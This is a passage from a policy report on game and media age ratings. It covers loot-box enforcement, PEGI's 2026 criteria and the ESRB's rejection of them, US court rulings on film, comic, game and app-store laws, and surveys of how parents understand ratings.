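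Before the deadline, the researchers had sent Ukie and Apple evidence of the violations. Months later, every game that had broken the rules was still breaking them, and Apple had not removed any. Ukie could not enforce its principles on its own, and it responded to the study by questioning the researchers' motives and results. It also pointed to a then-unpublished government-commissioned study on which Xiao was a consultant. The sample covers only the most profitable games, but a regulator would be expected to check those first. Advertising also fell short. GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds most social media ads ignore loot box label requirements* reported that only 7% of the advertisements Xiao examined for such games on Meta's platforms and TikTok disclosed loot boxes as British and EU rules require.

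Laws improved compliance in some places but not everywhere. In an earlier comparison of popular iPhone games, Xiao and colleagues found that 95.6% of those with loot boxes disclosed the odds in mainland China, where the law required it, compared with 64% in Britain, where only Apple's rules required it. Belgium declared paid loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018, but in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold them. The Belgian regulator lacked the staff to police thousands of foreign game companies. A legal ban, like a voluntary label, can fail because nobody checks the products.

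### Europe lets features raise the age

Germany moved first. A 2021 amendment to its youth protection act obliged the USK to consider "gambling-like mechanisms" when setting age ratings from January 2023, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box State of Play 2023*. EA's football series, previously approved for all ages in Germany, went up to 12. TechSpot attributes the change mainly to the series' in-game purchases and rewards for regular play. Xiao found that the USK appeared to give every game with loot boxes at least a 12, although it had not announced such a rule.

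PEGI followed in March 2026 with criteria for newly submitted games, which took effect on June 1. They cover spending, purchases with random contents, pressure to return to the game and communication between players. The table combines descriptions from PEGI, VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) and the law firm Bird & Bird.

| Feature | Minimum PEGI age |
|---|---|
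| Offers limited by time or quantity, such as paid subscriptions or countdown timers | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes and card packs | 16, and in some cases 18 |
| Purchases tied to cryptocurrency or tradeable digital tokens that the game requires | 18 |
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Loss of status or content for not coming back | 12 |
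| Online chat with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |

PEGI distinguished between rewarding players who return and punishing those who don't. At the June meeting, it compared daily quests to an episode that ends on a cliffhanger, which need not be harmful, and said the 7 rating was mainly to inform parents. It saw taking away something a player has already earned as different because younger children do not understand the penalty. Very few games would get an 18 for open chat, since most have at least basic safeguards.

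The evidence for the loot-box rule was weaker than a jump from 3 to 16 might suggest. According to the meeting notes, academics had pointed out that there was no firm proof that loot boxes harm players or turn them into gamblers, but PEGI still chose 16. PEGI has said the changes bring it into line with Germany, yet its minimum age for loot boxes is four years higher than the one Germany's USK seemed to use.

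These criteria would fit parts of an AI companion quite well. Three of the five companion apps that researchers examined in November 2025 gave a daily reward, which would give a game a rating of at least 7. A paid subscription would raise that to 12, as would a relationship level that fell when the user stayed away. The criteria would miss other features, such as a character begging a departing user to stay. The begging takes away nothing the user has earned, and the chat rule covers contact with other people rather than with a character the company controls. PEGI chose features that a developer can report with a yes or no, but emotional pressure in a conversation is a matter of degree.

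### Why the ESRB refused

The ESRB said in March that it would not adopt PEGI's changes to age ratings. WN Hub's *The ESRB has decided against implementing the PEGI age-rating modifications* (2026) reports the ESRB's view that parents want early notice of online interaction and spending, but that an age rating that mixed these with content might mislead them.

There is a good argument for rating features separately from content. Under PEGI's system, a football game and a violent war game can both be rated 16, and a parent who looks only at the number cannot tell whether the reason is violence or in-game purchases. Features also differ from content because parents can often switch them off. If a father has already blocked purchases on his daughter's console, the loot boxes no longer matter much, but the football game is still rated 16. He might reasonably decide the rating is silly and pay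 less attention to it on the next game, where the reason could be graphic violence.

Dirk Bosmans, PEGI's director general, conceded that a single age rating could lose some detail, but questioned whether adding information to a rating leaves parents less informed. PEGI still prints the reason beside the age, as in "PEGI 16 – Paid random items", so a parent who reads the whole label can distinguish the football game from the war game. Parents had also told PEGI that they worried more about screen time and spending than about content. Settings protect only the children whose parents use them, whereas an age rating can also work through shops. VGC notes that in Britain and other countries that have written PEGI into law, shops may not sell a game rated 16 to a child under 16, while the American label gives shops no reason to refuse a sale.

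The ESRB's argument that mixing features with content confuses parents also justifies, at most, keeping features out of the age rating. The board could still put them in a separate notice, as it already does for loot boxes. But TechSpot reports that the board has no plans to flag daily quests or similar systems at all, so neither the age rating nor a separate notice warns parents in the United States about features that encourage a child to play every day.

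The *Genshin Impact* error is another reason to prefer PEGI's approach. ESRB testers paid less attention to features because features could not change a rating. Higher age ratings are unlikely to make companies redesign their games, though. Germany's ratings board, the USK, gives a lower rating to games that keep spending off by default, but in two years it saw only one game that did so. PEGI offers a similar reduction. Companies evidently earn more from leaving purchases on than they expect to lose from a higher age rating.

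Politics may explain the split as well as principle does. A German law had already forced one European board to act. In June, PEGI's representatives spoke openly about using self-regulation to prevent rules that would be worse for the platforms, and said that self-regulation needs some government pressure to work.

### The first re-ratings

The clearest result so far is *EA Sports FC 27*. In September, Raisbeck (2026) reported in *FC 27 age rating explained* that the game had received a PEGI 16, when every earlier game in the series had been rated 3. In America it was still rated E for Everyone in October, according to PC Gamer's *EA Sports FC 27 gets a PEGI 16 rating in Europe*. The game's purchases thus raised its age rating in Europe but had no effect on it in America.

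In October PEGI also began re-rating games already on sale. Download-only games that were rated 3, 7 or 12 and have paid random items all go to 16. VGC's examples include *Pokémon Go*, *Pokémon Trading Card Game Pocket* and *Zenless Zone Zero*.

*Pokémon Go* shows that even a yes-or-no feature can be hard to define. It was one of the five games that IARC declined to label in 2023. Players hatch eggs in incubators without knowing which creature will emerge, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as a loot box. Three years later, the game has a rating that depends on counting it as one, unless its makers have since added another random purchase. *Mario Kart Tour* is also on VGC's list, although Xiao recorded that its loot boxes had been removed by January 2023. Nintendo may have introduced a different random purchase since, or PEGI may have relied on an outdated record.

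PEGI mostly exempts games sold on disc from re-rating. It reasons that they have a natural lifespan and that there is little point in re-rating an old football game when the next one is about to appear. *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16* (Kicevski, 2026) found that *FC 25* was still rated 3 even though PEGI's own entry for it listed paid random items. A parent who compared the boxes of *FC 25* and *FC 27* could easily conclude that the older game was safer for a young child, or that the newer one had become violent.

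The new questions will also take time to reach phone games, because IARC is adding them to its questionnaire one store at a time. PEGI had recorded loot boxes for several years, so it could find the older games that had them. It has no records of daily rewards or penalties for staying away, so it cannot tell which older games have them. Those games will keep their ratings until someone asks their developers the new questions.

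## Whether ratings or the courts kept legislation away

Whether ratings or the courts did more to keep legislation away depends on the year, because the Supreme Court's view of popular entertainment changed almost completely between 1915 and 2011. Defenders of self-regulation often say that it kept governments out, and the timing is consistent with that. Publishers adopted the Comics Code about six months after the first Senate hearings of 1954, and game companies promised ratings on the morning of the 1993 hearing. But American courts were extending free speech protection over the same decades, so judges might have struck down the threatened laws even if the industries had not regulated themselves.

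### When states could censor films

Ohio set up a film censorship board in 1913 and told it to pass only films of a "moral, educational, or amusing and harmless character". Mutual Film sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on February 23, 1915, in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*. It held that showing films was "a business, pure and simple" and that films could do harm because they were so attractive. Mutual also objected that nobody could know in advance what the board would consider moral. The justices replied that words like "moral" get their meaning from common experience.

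The speech ruling interpreted Ohio's constitution, not the First Amendment, the federal guarantee of free speech. But its effect was much wider, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, films had no free speech protection for the next 37 years.

The Production Code's adoption and its stricter enforcement from 1934 both fell within those years. Courts were not restraining lawmakers, and little in their rulings suggested that they would have stopped Congress from creating a federal board. The case that self-regulation prevented a law is therefore stronger for this period than for most others. The Code may have saved the studios from a federal censor, but state boards went on cutting films throughout its best years.

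### Comics after *Winters*

Comics publishers had more legal protection. On March 29, 1948, in *Winters v. New York*, the Supreme Court struck down a state law against publications that massed together stories of "bloodshed and lust" so as to incite crime. The Court found the law too vague. It saw nothing of value in such magazines but held that they deserved as much protection as the best literature.

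Soon after the ruling, New York's legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional under *Winters*. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the veto in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about video games. Many other states debated comics bills over the next few years without adopting them, which History Matters attributes partly to *Winters*. Self-regulation can hardly explain why those bills failed, because the publishers' first code was collapsing in those years.

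The much stricter Code of 1954 did not stop state legislation either. New York and several other states passed comics laws around 1955, when the new seal was already appearing on covers. Some of these laws later failed in court. In *Adams v. Hinkle* (1958), Washington State's supreme court struck down a 1955 law that required comics dealers to hold a licence. In *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (1959), California's supreme court struck down a county ban on selling crime comics to minors.

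This record suggests that the courts did more than ratings to keep legislation away, but court cases took years. Wholesalers were already refusing William Gaines's comics in the summer of 1954, and a ruling in 1958 would have come too late to help him. The Code helped publishers mainly by persuading wholesalers to keep carrying their comics, which no judge could have ordered them to do.

### A real threat in 1968

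The Supreme Court reversed its position on films on May 26, 1952, in *Burstyn v. Wilson*. New York had withdrawn the licence of an Italian film, *The Miracle*, which it ruled sacrilegious. The Court held that films were protected speech and that a state could not ban one for being sacrilegious. It left open whether a carefully written law could ban the showing of obscene films.

The Supreme Court decided two cases about children on April 22, 1968. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, it upheld a ban on selling minors sexual material that was obscene for them, even if adults had a right to buy it. Because obscenity has no First Amendment protection, the state only had to show that it "was not irrational" to believe the material harmed minors. In *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court struck down an ordinance that let a city board classify films as unsuitable for people under sixteen, because the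 board's standards were too vague. The justices did not object to age classification itself.

A city lawyer could conclude from the two decisions that a precisely worded age limit on sexual films would survive in court. The film association launched its ratings about six months later, and Valenti later named the Court's support for such restrictions among his reasons for acting. Studios and theatre owners faced laws that judges might well have upheld, so the 1968 ratings probably played a real part in keeping those laws from spreading. This applies mainly to laws on sexual content, because the Court has never extended the *Ginsberg* exception to violence.

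### Game laws and the *Brown* decision

Senator Lieberman was considering the First Amendment before he drafted anything on games. Rossen reports in *'Finish Him!'* that Lieberman would have preferred to ban the most violent games, but pressed for ratings instead because he recognised that a ban would be constitutionally difficult. The ESRB displaced his bill for a government rating body, and no court decided whether such a body would have been constitutional.

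The ESRB did not deter other lawmakers. Indianapolis, St. Louis County, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Louisiana and California all restricted minors' access to violent games after the ratings existed, and federal courts blocked all of these laws. California passed its law in 2005, the year of the Hot Coffee scandal. It banned selling or renting a game to minors if players could kill, maim or sexually assault a human figure and the game met tests modelled on those for obscenity. Packages had to carry the number 18, and a violation could cost a seller up to $1,000.

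The Supreme Court struck the law down on June 27, 2011, by seven votes to two. Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the justices, applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. He found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and cited Hansel and Gretel baking their captor in an oven. California argued that games were different because players control the violence. Scalia answered that some storybooks had let children choose what happened next since at least 1969.

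The evidence of harm was also weak. The studies California cited showed correlations and very small effects. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The law also did not restrict violent cartoons, and it allowed any parent, aunt or uncle to give a child the restricted games.

Scalia then used the ESRB's ratings as an argument against the state. The U.S. Supreme Court cited the FTC's favourable 2009 report on game companies and concluded that the voluntary system "does much to ensure" that minors could not buy seriously violent games alone. It held that filling the "remaining modest gap" could not be a compelling interest. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that about 20% of under-17s could still buy M-rated games. Scalia replied that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to minors, although such sales had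 long been illegal.

The ratings contributed to the ruling in *Brown*, because a reasonably well-enforced voluntary scheme made the statute look unnecessary. But they were probably not decisive. The Court said that the law's failure to cover other violent media was enough by itself to defeat it. Game companies were also winning these cases well before shops enforced the ratings properly. In 2003, when most of the children in the FTC's test purchases could still buy M-rated games, an appeals court rejected St. Louis County's ordinance.

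Samuel Alito and John Roberts agreed only that California's wording was too imprecise. Alito warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. His reasoning leaves room for a narrower law on a product less like a book than *Mortal Kombat* is, though five justices rejected a similar argument in the same case.

### Britain and Canada

Two countries without a First Amendment legislated against comics in the same period. In 1949, Canada's Parliament made it a crime to print or sell "crime comics", defined as publications made up largely of pictures of crimes. E. Davie Fulton, an opposition member, had campaigned for the ban after two boys who read such comics killed a man in British Columbia. The ban stayed in the criminal code until 2018.

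Britain followed with the Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955, which covered picture stories of crime, violence or horror that would tend to corrupt a child who read them. Prosecutors needed the Attorney General's consent to use the act, and they used it very rarely.

Both laws support the view that the American constitution made a large difference. Lawmakers in all three countries heard similar complaints, often about the same American comics, yet only Canada and Britain enacted national bans. Britain's Parliament passed its ban after the American Code had come into force, so cleaner American comics were not enough to prevent it.

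The Canadian and British cases cannot show much about self-regulation, though. Before the laws passed, neither country's publishers had an office like Charles Murphy's checking every page, so nobody knows whether a strict code would have satisfied lawmakers. A government with a parliamentary majority can also pass a bill far more easily than a divided Congress. Because both countries differed from the United States in several ways, their laws are better evidence that alarm about comics could produce legislation than that free speech rulings alone prevented it in the United States.

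Britain later gave legal force in shops to PEGI, the game industry's own age ratings. American governments have found it much harder to make game ratings legally binding.

### Borrowing a private rating

American courts have repeatedly refused to let lawmakers write the film and game industries' own ratings into law. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha* (1970), a federal court blocked a Wisconsin city's ordinance that used the film association's ratings to decide which films minors could see. The same year, in *Motion Picture Association of America v. Specter*, another court rejected a Pennsylvania law that penalised theatres for showing trailers for adult-rated films at family screenings. Minnesota later tried to fine under-17s up to $25 for buying or renting games rated M or AO, but lost in court in 2006 and again on appeal in 2008.

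Film ratings are hard to write into law because the film board estimates what most parents would think suitable, whereas a state can restrict a film for children only if it falls into a narrow legal category such as obscenity. As a private body, the board also owes the public no hearing and can change its standards when it likes. The court rulings would have seriously hindered the proposal in Congress, after the Columbine shooting, to write film ratings into law. They don't prevent theatres or shops from choosing to enforce the ratings.

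### Ratings as compelled speech

A government that cannot adopt an existing rating might order companies to write their own. The First Amendment also limits this, because it protects people from being made to express the state's opinions as well as from censorship. In 2009, an appeals court rejected the "18" label required by California's game law for this reason. The court had struck down the law's sales ban, so the label no longer reflected a legal age limit and only conveyed the state's opinion of the game.

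The fullest recent ruling concerns books. According to Justia's summary of *Book People, Inc. v. Wong* (2024), Texas's READER Act, passed in 2023, required anyone selling books to public schools to rate for sexual content every title they had ever sold to the schools or would sell to them. The state education agency could overrule a rating. Schools could not buy from sellers who refused the correction, and the agency would list those sellers on its website.

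Blue Willow, a bookshop that joined the lawsuit, estimated that rating would cost $200 to $1,000 a book, and that rating the books already sold would cost between $4 million and $500 million. Its annual sales were just over $1 million. The Fifth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted that even the lower total would be a real injury.

On January 17, 2024, the court upheld an order stopping Texas's education commissioner from enforcing the law. The judges rejected the state's argument that the ratings were the government's own speech, partly because the public would take the ratings for the booksellers' views, according to LexBlog's *In Bed with Book Vendors* (2024). Texas also relied on an exception that lets governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. That argument failed because deciding whether a book is sexually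 explicit requires judgment, according to Heartland Daily News.

In April 2024, a dissenting opinion in the Fifth Circuit's *Book People, Incorporated v. Wong* argued that the act compelled nobody to speak, because a school was a customer asking a seller questions before buying. The comparison works for the initial questions but less well for the rest of the act, since ordinary customers cannot correct a seller's answer and then bar other customers from buying.

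A state could more safely require an AI companion company to disclose a fact, such as that its app sends messages to absent users, than to label the app "emotionally manipulative", a judgment the company could reasonably dispute. Voluntary labels can include such judgments. Even the Cato Institute's *Book People v. Wong*, which opposed the Texas law, accepts that booksellers may rate books however they like.

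### The fight over app-store ratings

Texas has since tried again with its App Store Accountability Act, which requires developers to assign every app, and everything sold inside it, to one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Developers must also name the content or other features that led to the rating. Stores must display this information, check each user's age and get a parent's consent for every download or purchase by a minor. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation.

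In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the act on December 23, nine days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. The act covered dictionaries and weather apps as well as social media, and Texas had not shown that all of these harmed children. Pitman also noted that the act gave developers no guidance on what suited each age group, so a company could follow an existing industry standard and still break the law.

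On June 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the act while the appeal continued. Its order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) treated the act as regulating, at most, commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale, which states have much more freedom to regulate. Even free apps counted, because users provide their data and accept a contract. The court also noted that a developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

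Industry groups asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. In its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued that many Americans reach news, books and other fully protected speech through app stores. The justices refused the request on July 6 without giving reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The refusal does not settle whether the act is constitutional. On August 4, the Fifth Circuit heard argument on whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall (Swift, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*, 2026).

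*Brown* gives the act's opponents a strong argument. In a footnote, Scalia accepted that a state might enforce a parent's ban, but not that it could require a parent's consent before children hear speech. Otherwise, he wrote, a state could require written consent before a teenager attended a political rally. Texas requires consent before a teenager downloads a newspaper's app. The Fifth Circuit's answer depends on treating the download as a contract rather than as access to the newspaper, but most people download a newspaper's app to read the newspaper.

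Neither court decided whether the required ratings are compelled speech, even though the Fifth Circuit had ruled against Texas's book ratings two years earlier. The state is in a better position than it was with the book ratings, because developers rate their own products rather than other people's and can use an industry questionnaire instead of a standard written by officials.

Other states have followed Texas's approach or started their own. CCIA, the technology trade group that sued Texas, also challenged Utah's law in February, calling it "de facto compelled speech" (CCIA, 2026). Utah amended the law while the case was pending, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Update on Utah App Store Law*, and the group dropped its suit in April. Utah now relies on private lawsuits for enforcement, while Texas relies on its attorney general (Deseret News, 2026). That may make Utah's law harder to challenge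 before it is enforced, because companies normally sue the official who would enforce a law against them. Louisiana has amended a similar law, and Alabama's starts on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

The law in this area is still changing. On October 28, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit set aside a July decision on a separate Texas social media law so that all the court's active judges could rehear the case.

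### Who deserves the credit

Threats of legislation clearly produced codes and ratings. Companies that had resisted common rules for years accepted them within months of a hearing, and several of the people involved said they were trying to avoid a law. It is much less clear that the codes and ratings prevented legislation. The evidence is strongest for film, because courts would have allowed censorship in the 1930s and, by 1968, had just approved some limits for children. It is weaker for comics and violent games, because legislatures passed laws despite the seals and ratings, and judges threw out many of those laws.

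The threat of a law can push companies to adopt ratings even if courts would strike the law down. California's game law never took effect, but the industry spent about six years in court defeating it. A company may reasonably prefer a rating board to that expense and to the publicity of defending its most violent product before the Supreme Court. Politicians also gain from voluntary ratings, because they can claim a result without risking a defeat in court.

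App stores show that voluntary ratings can also lose their value as a defence. Apple, Google and Amazon all had ratings before Texas passed its law. In *Brown*, a working voluntary system had counted against the state. But in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit found that stores had encouraged minors to download apps without giving parents accurate information about the content, and it treated the industry's rating standards as a convenient way for developers to obey the law.

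## What parents and players understood from the ratings

Ratings can satisfy lawmakers without helping parents. The main evidence on whether they help comes from surveys, which often fail to distinguish between recognising a symbol, knowing what it means, agreeing with how the board applied it, and acting on it. A parent who has often seen "PG-13" on posters may still think it bars twelve-year-olds, and a parent may buy an M-rated game for a ten-year-old despite knowing what the M means.

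ESRB (2007) welcomed a Federal Trade Commission report on game ratings, saying that the "overwhelming majority of parents" knew the ratings, understood them, agreed with them and used them. The FTC had surveyed 1,311 parents and 354 children for the report in 2006. It found that 87% of parents knew of the ratings, and 61% of parents whose children played games said they used them most or all of the time. Of the parents familiar with the system, 64% said the ratings matched their own view most or all of the time, which is a little over half of all the parents surveyed. The survey barely tested understanding. Among familiar parents, 94% said the ratings were easy to understand, but only half could name three of them without prompting.

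### Recognising a symbol and knowing its meaning

Film ratings are the best known, yet parents have confused them with other labels. In 2000, interviewers for the Federal Trade Commission's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey* telephoned 256 parents about films. Of these, 91% knew that films had ratings, and most of those called themselves very or moderately familiar with the system. When the interviewers then read out labels that films do not use, including the game category "Mature", 40% of parents accepted them as film ratings.

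Parents did better when they only had to put ratings in order. The Federal Trade Commission (2009) surveyed about 1,000 parents of children aged 7 to 16, and 88% knew that an R was stricter than a PG-13. That is probably enough for choosing between two rated films, but it is less help with unrated DVDs. Studios were selling unrated versions of films that had been rated R or PG-13 in theatres, and these sometimes restored scenes cut to get the rating. A third of parents did not know that such versions existed. Among those who did, only 29% mentioned that an unrated version might contain more violence or other adult material.

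The music industry's Parental Advisory label caused more basic confusion. In the 2000 survey, 55% of parents who said they knew the label thought it had something to do with a child's age, although it sets no age. Separately, 44% of all parents familiar with the label said it did a good or excellent job of telling them about violence. The label marks explicit content without saying whether it is violent, so parents can evidently be satisfied with a label they have misunderstood.

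The most detailed test of what rating symbols mean to people comes from television. American broadcasters introduced ratings in 1997 that combined age categories with letters for types of content. The Kaiser Family Foundation, an independent health charity, surveyed 1,358 parents about the symbols in April 1998. The table, from the foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998), shows the share who could define each one.

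| Symbol | Meaning | Parents who could define it |
|---|---|---|
| TV-PG | Parental guidance suggested | 70% |
| TV-14 | For children 14 and older | 63% |
| TV-G | For all ages | 62% |
| V | Violence | 55% |
| S | Sexual content | 44% |
| TV-MA | For mature audiences | 41% |
| TV-Y7 | For children 7 and older | 41% |
| L | Adult language | 40% |
| TV-Y | For all children | 34% |
| FV | Fantasy violence | 7% |
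| D | Suggestive dialogue | 2% |

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reports a survey of 800 parents that found little improvement in the worst results from 1998. The V label, for violence, was understood by 62%, and the D label, for suggestive dialogue, by 5%. The choice of letter probably explains part of the difference. V is the first letter of "violence", which parents worry about, whereas D stands only for "dialogue", which few parents would object to. Some parents also misread the age ratings. In 1998, 8% of parents with children under ten who knew of the ratings thought TV-Y7 meant a programme for children *under* seven.

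The television industry's own figures look much better. MediaPost's *Parents Say TV Program Ratings Help Decide What Kids Can Watch* reports a survey by the board that oversees the ratings, in which 91% of parents said they understood them. Parents may have learned more about the system by then, but the question was also much easier. A father who knew TV-PG but had never noticed the D could honestly say he understood the ratings "somewhat well", as 44% did, while Kaiser's interviewers would have found that he didn't know what the D meant.

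According to Kaiser, only 26% of parents in 1998 knew that the television industry rated its own programmes, and another 26% thought an independent board rated them. Parents who think an independent board assigns the ratings have no reason to allow for the broadcaster's interest in a mild one. Half the parents who used the ratings had disagreed with one, but only 12% said they would know where to complain. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that labels are accurate, and that includes the lack of complaints to the ESRB about its loot-box notices.

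### Agreement, and who asked about it

Industry-funded surveys sometimes produced less flattering results than government surveys. The Federal Trade Commission compared its 2006 results with those of the ESRB's surveys from the same year. The ESRB found slightly lower awareness, at 83%, and slightly fewer parents regularly using content descriptors, at 51% against the FTC's 54%. But it found more parents regularly using the age rating, at 74% against 61%.

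The ESRB's and FTC's findings differed most on how often parents agreed with the ratings. In a study for the ESRB, parents found the ratings "about right" 82% of the time, while 64% of parents familiar with the ratings told the FTC that they usually matched their own view. The ESRB's studies of this kind asked parents to judge particular games, whereas the FTC asked them to think back over all the games they had come across, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

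The ESRB's headline figure also hides how much agreement varied by category. Parents agreed with 90% of E ratings, but with only 71% of E10+ ratings and 72% of M ratings. When they disagreed, they were more than twice as likely to call a rating too lenient as too strict. For E10+, 23% of the verdicts were "too lenient". Parents of ten-year-olds have to rely on that category, and the high agreement on E ratings is not much help to them there.

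David Walsh and Douglas Gentile found a similar pattern in *A validity test of movie, television, and video game ratings* (*Pediatrics*, 2001). They had parents score products with a tool called KidScore and compared the results with the official ratings. The parents agreed when an industry had marked a product as unsuitable for children, but they disagreed with many of the ratings that called a product suitable for a given age, mostly because of violence. KidScore came from the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group that Walsh ran, and people who score a film for violence item by item may judge it more harshly than they would when watching it for entertainment. But although their sponsors wanted opposite things, his results and the ESRB's both indicate that parents trust a rating more when it restricts a product than when it approves one for children.

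Campaigners could choose a hard question just as an industry could choose an easy one. In 2005 Walsh's institute reported that only 40% of parents understood *all* the game symbols. This is compatible with the FTC's finding that 94% of parents familiar with the ratings called them easy, because a parent can find a system easy and still misunderstand one category. Questions about accuracy varied in the same way. In the film association's 2026 survey, 83% of parents called film ratings accurate. In a national study that Gentile led a decade after the television ratings appeared, only 5% or 6% said that ratings were *always* accurate, a standard no rating system could meet.

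Parents had relatively little confidence in the accuracy of television ratings, which broadcasters assign to their own programmes. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's 2001 survey, 51% of parents who had used the ratings thought most shows were rated accurately, and 40% thought most were not. In 1998, 71% of users had called the information "reasonably accurate", but the change in wording makes it hard to tell whether parents had become less satisfied.

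### Ages or descriptions

Parents usually say they prefer descriptions to age categories. Of those who used the television ratings in 1998, 64% told the Kaiser Family Foundation that the content letters were more useful, and 22% chose the age ratings. Yet the same parents understood most of the age ratings better than most of the letters. They seem to have wanted the information the letters stood for, but in many cases did not get it.

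For Gentile's study, which asked the question more directly, Harris Polls and Research Now surveyed 2,392 parents. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* (2011) presented the results as a preference for detailed content information. In the survey, 76% of parents wanted detailed content ratings as well as age-based ones, which supports adding descriptions but doesn't show that parents wanted to abolish age ratings.

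The better argument for descriptions is that parents disagreed about the right ages. Regular churchgoers had very different views from other parents on when a child could see a given kind of content. A board that tries to rate as "most parents" would, as the film board does, will therefore disappoint many parents however carefully it works, while a description lets each family apply its own limit. But the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in a note on the study that parents using descriptions would still have to decide at what age to allow each kind of content, and that researchers were still studying the effects of such content on children.

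Walsh and Gentile had proposed a single rating system for all media, which would have prevented the mix-up between film, game and music labels. In a 2001 Kaiser survey, 40% of parents said one system would be more useful than several, 38% said it would make little difference and 17% said it would be less useful.

### From reading a rating to acting on it

People can only use a rating they have noticed, and the FTC ran an experiment on that. In 2009 its interviewers stopped 422 parents in shopping malls and handed each of them the case of a violent film rated PG-13 or R. About half got the ordinary case, with the rating in small print on the back. The others got the same case with the rating and the reasons for it also in a white box on the front. Parents could look for as long as they liked before handing it back and answering questions. The Federal Trade Commission reported these results:

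| What the parent did | Rating on back only | Rating on front and back |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the case had a rating | 63% | 81% |
| Recalled the rating correctly | 55% | 78% |
| Recalled at least one reason correctly | 23% | 42% |

Moving the rating to the front helped a great deal, but most parents still could not repeat a single reason for the rating a few minutes later. They remembered the letter far better than the explanation. This is a problem for the descriptors that parents say they prefer, and game publishers had made it worse by printing the age category on the front of the box and the descriptors on the back. The Federal Trade Commission's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) repeated earlier advice to put both on the front.

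Better-informed parents were not always stricter. Putting the rating on the front of the case lowered the share of parents likely to let their child watch *Stop-Loss* from 75% to 43%, but for *Joy Ride* the share rose from 53% to 67%. Both films were rated R. Only about fifty parents saw each version of each film, so the rise for *Joy Ride* could easily be chance, but the fall for *Stop-Loss* is too large for that. Parents may have learned from the rating that *Stop-Loss* was more violent than its cover art suggested.

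Surveys of behaviour depend on who answers. In the FTC's 2006 games survey, 85% of parents said they restricted what their child played, but only 65% of children said so. Forty percent of parents who knew the ratings said they let a child under 17 play M-rated games at least sometimes, while 57% of children, and 37% of those aged eight to ten, said they were allowed to. Some parents who allowed it had presumably read the label and decided that their child could cope, which is a legitimate use of an advisory rating. Of all the parents surveyed, 52% said they restricted games because of violence and 24% because of the rating, so many were judging games by something other than the rating symbol.

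Parents used the V-chip much less than they had said they would. The device, which American law has required in nearly all new televisions since January 2000, lets parents block programmes by rating. In 1998, 65% of parents told Kaiser they would use one if they had it. By 2001, 40% of parents owned one, but only 17% of those owners were using it to block programmes. More than half of the owners did not know they had one. Among those who did know, 36% had used it, so ignorance explains only part of the shortfall. The rest may have found it too much trouble or preferred to decide for themselves, the most common reason parents gave in 1998 for not relying on the ratings.

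In a survey of 1,431 parents that Sarah Vaala and colleagues published in 2017, 81% knew about the television ratings, but on the whole they still found them only "somewhat useful". Only 16% of the parents who knew about the ratings had ever used the V-chip. A control that parents must find and set up reaches far fewer families than a symbol on the screen, and even the symbol is easy to miss. In 1998, two-thirds of the parents who used the ratings had at some point looked for one and not seen it.

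### The forbidden fruit

A restrictive label may attract the people it is meant to keep away. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect. Senator Lieberman worried about it when he cited the advertisement for *Splatterhouse 3*.

Children's own accounts suggest that whether a label attracts them or puts them off depends on the child and the label. Kaiser's 1998 study included 446 children aged 10 to 17. A V for violence made 20% of them more interested in a programme and 19% less interested. It attracted 31% of boys but only 10% of girls. An S for sexual content attracted 9% and put off 35%, though teenagers may not have been frank about sexual content with a stranger on the family telephone. Among children aged 10 to 13, a TV-MA rating attracted 17% and put off 30%.

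A rating could also put children off a show by making it seem too young for them. Of the 36% of children who had decided for themselves not to watch something because of its rating, a quarter said they had thought the show was for younger kids.

Experiments can test whether a warning makes a program more appealing without asking children to explain their choices. Bushman and Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, gave American students descriptions of violent television films. A warning that advised viewer discretion made the students more interested in watching, but a label that only reported the violence did not. This suggested that labels should describe the content and leave out the advice.

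In *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth*, Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues (2009) had 310 children aged 7 to 17 read about invented games carrying PEGI's symbols. Restrictive age labels made the games more attractive, and so did the violence symbol, even though it only describes a game's content. The effect appeared even in seven- and eight-year-olds. But Gosselt, de Jong and van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, tested age and content ratings again and did not find that they made products more attractive.

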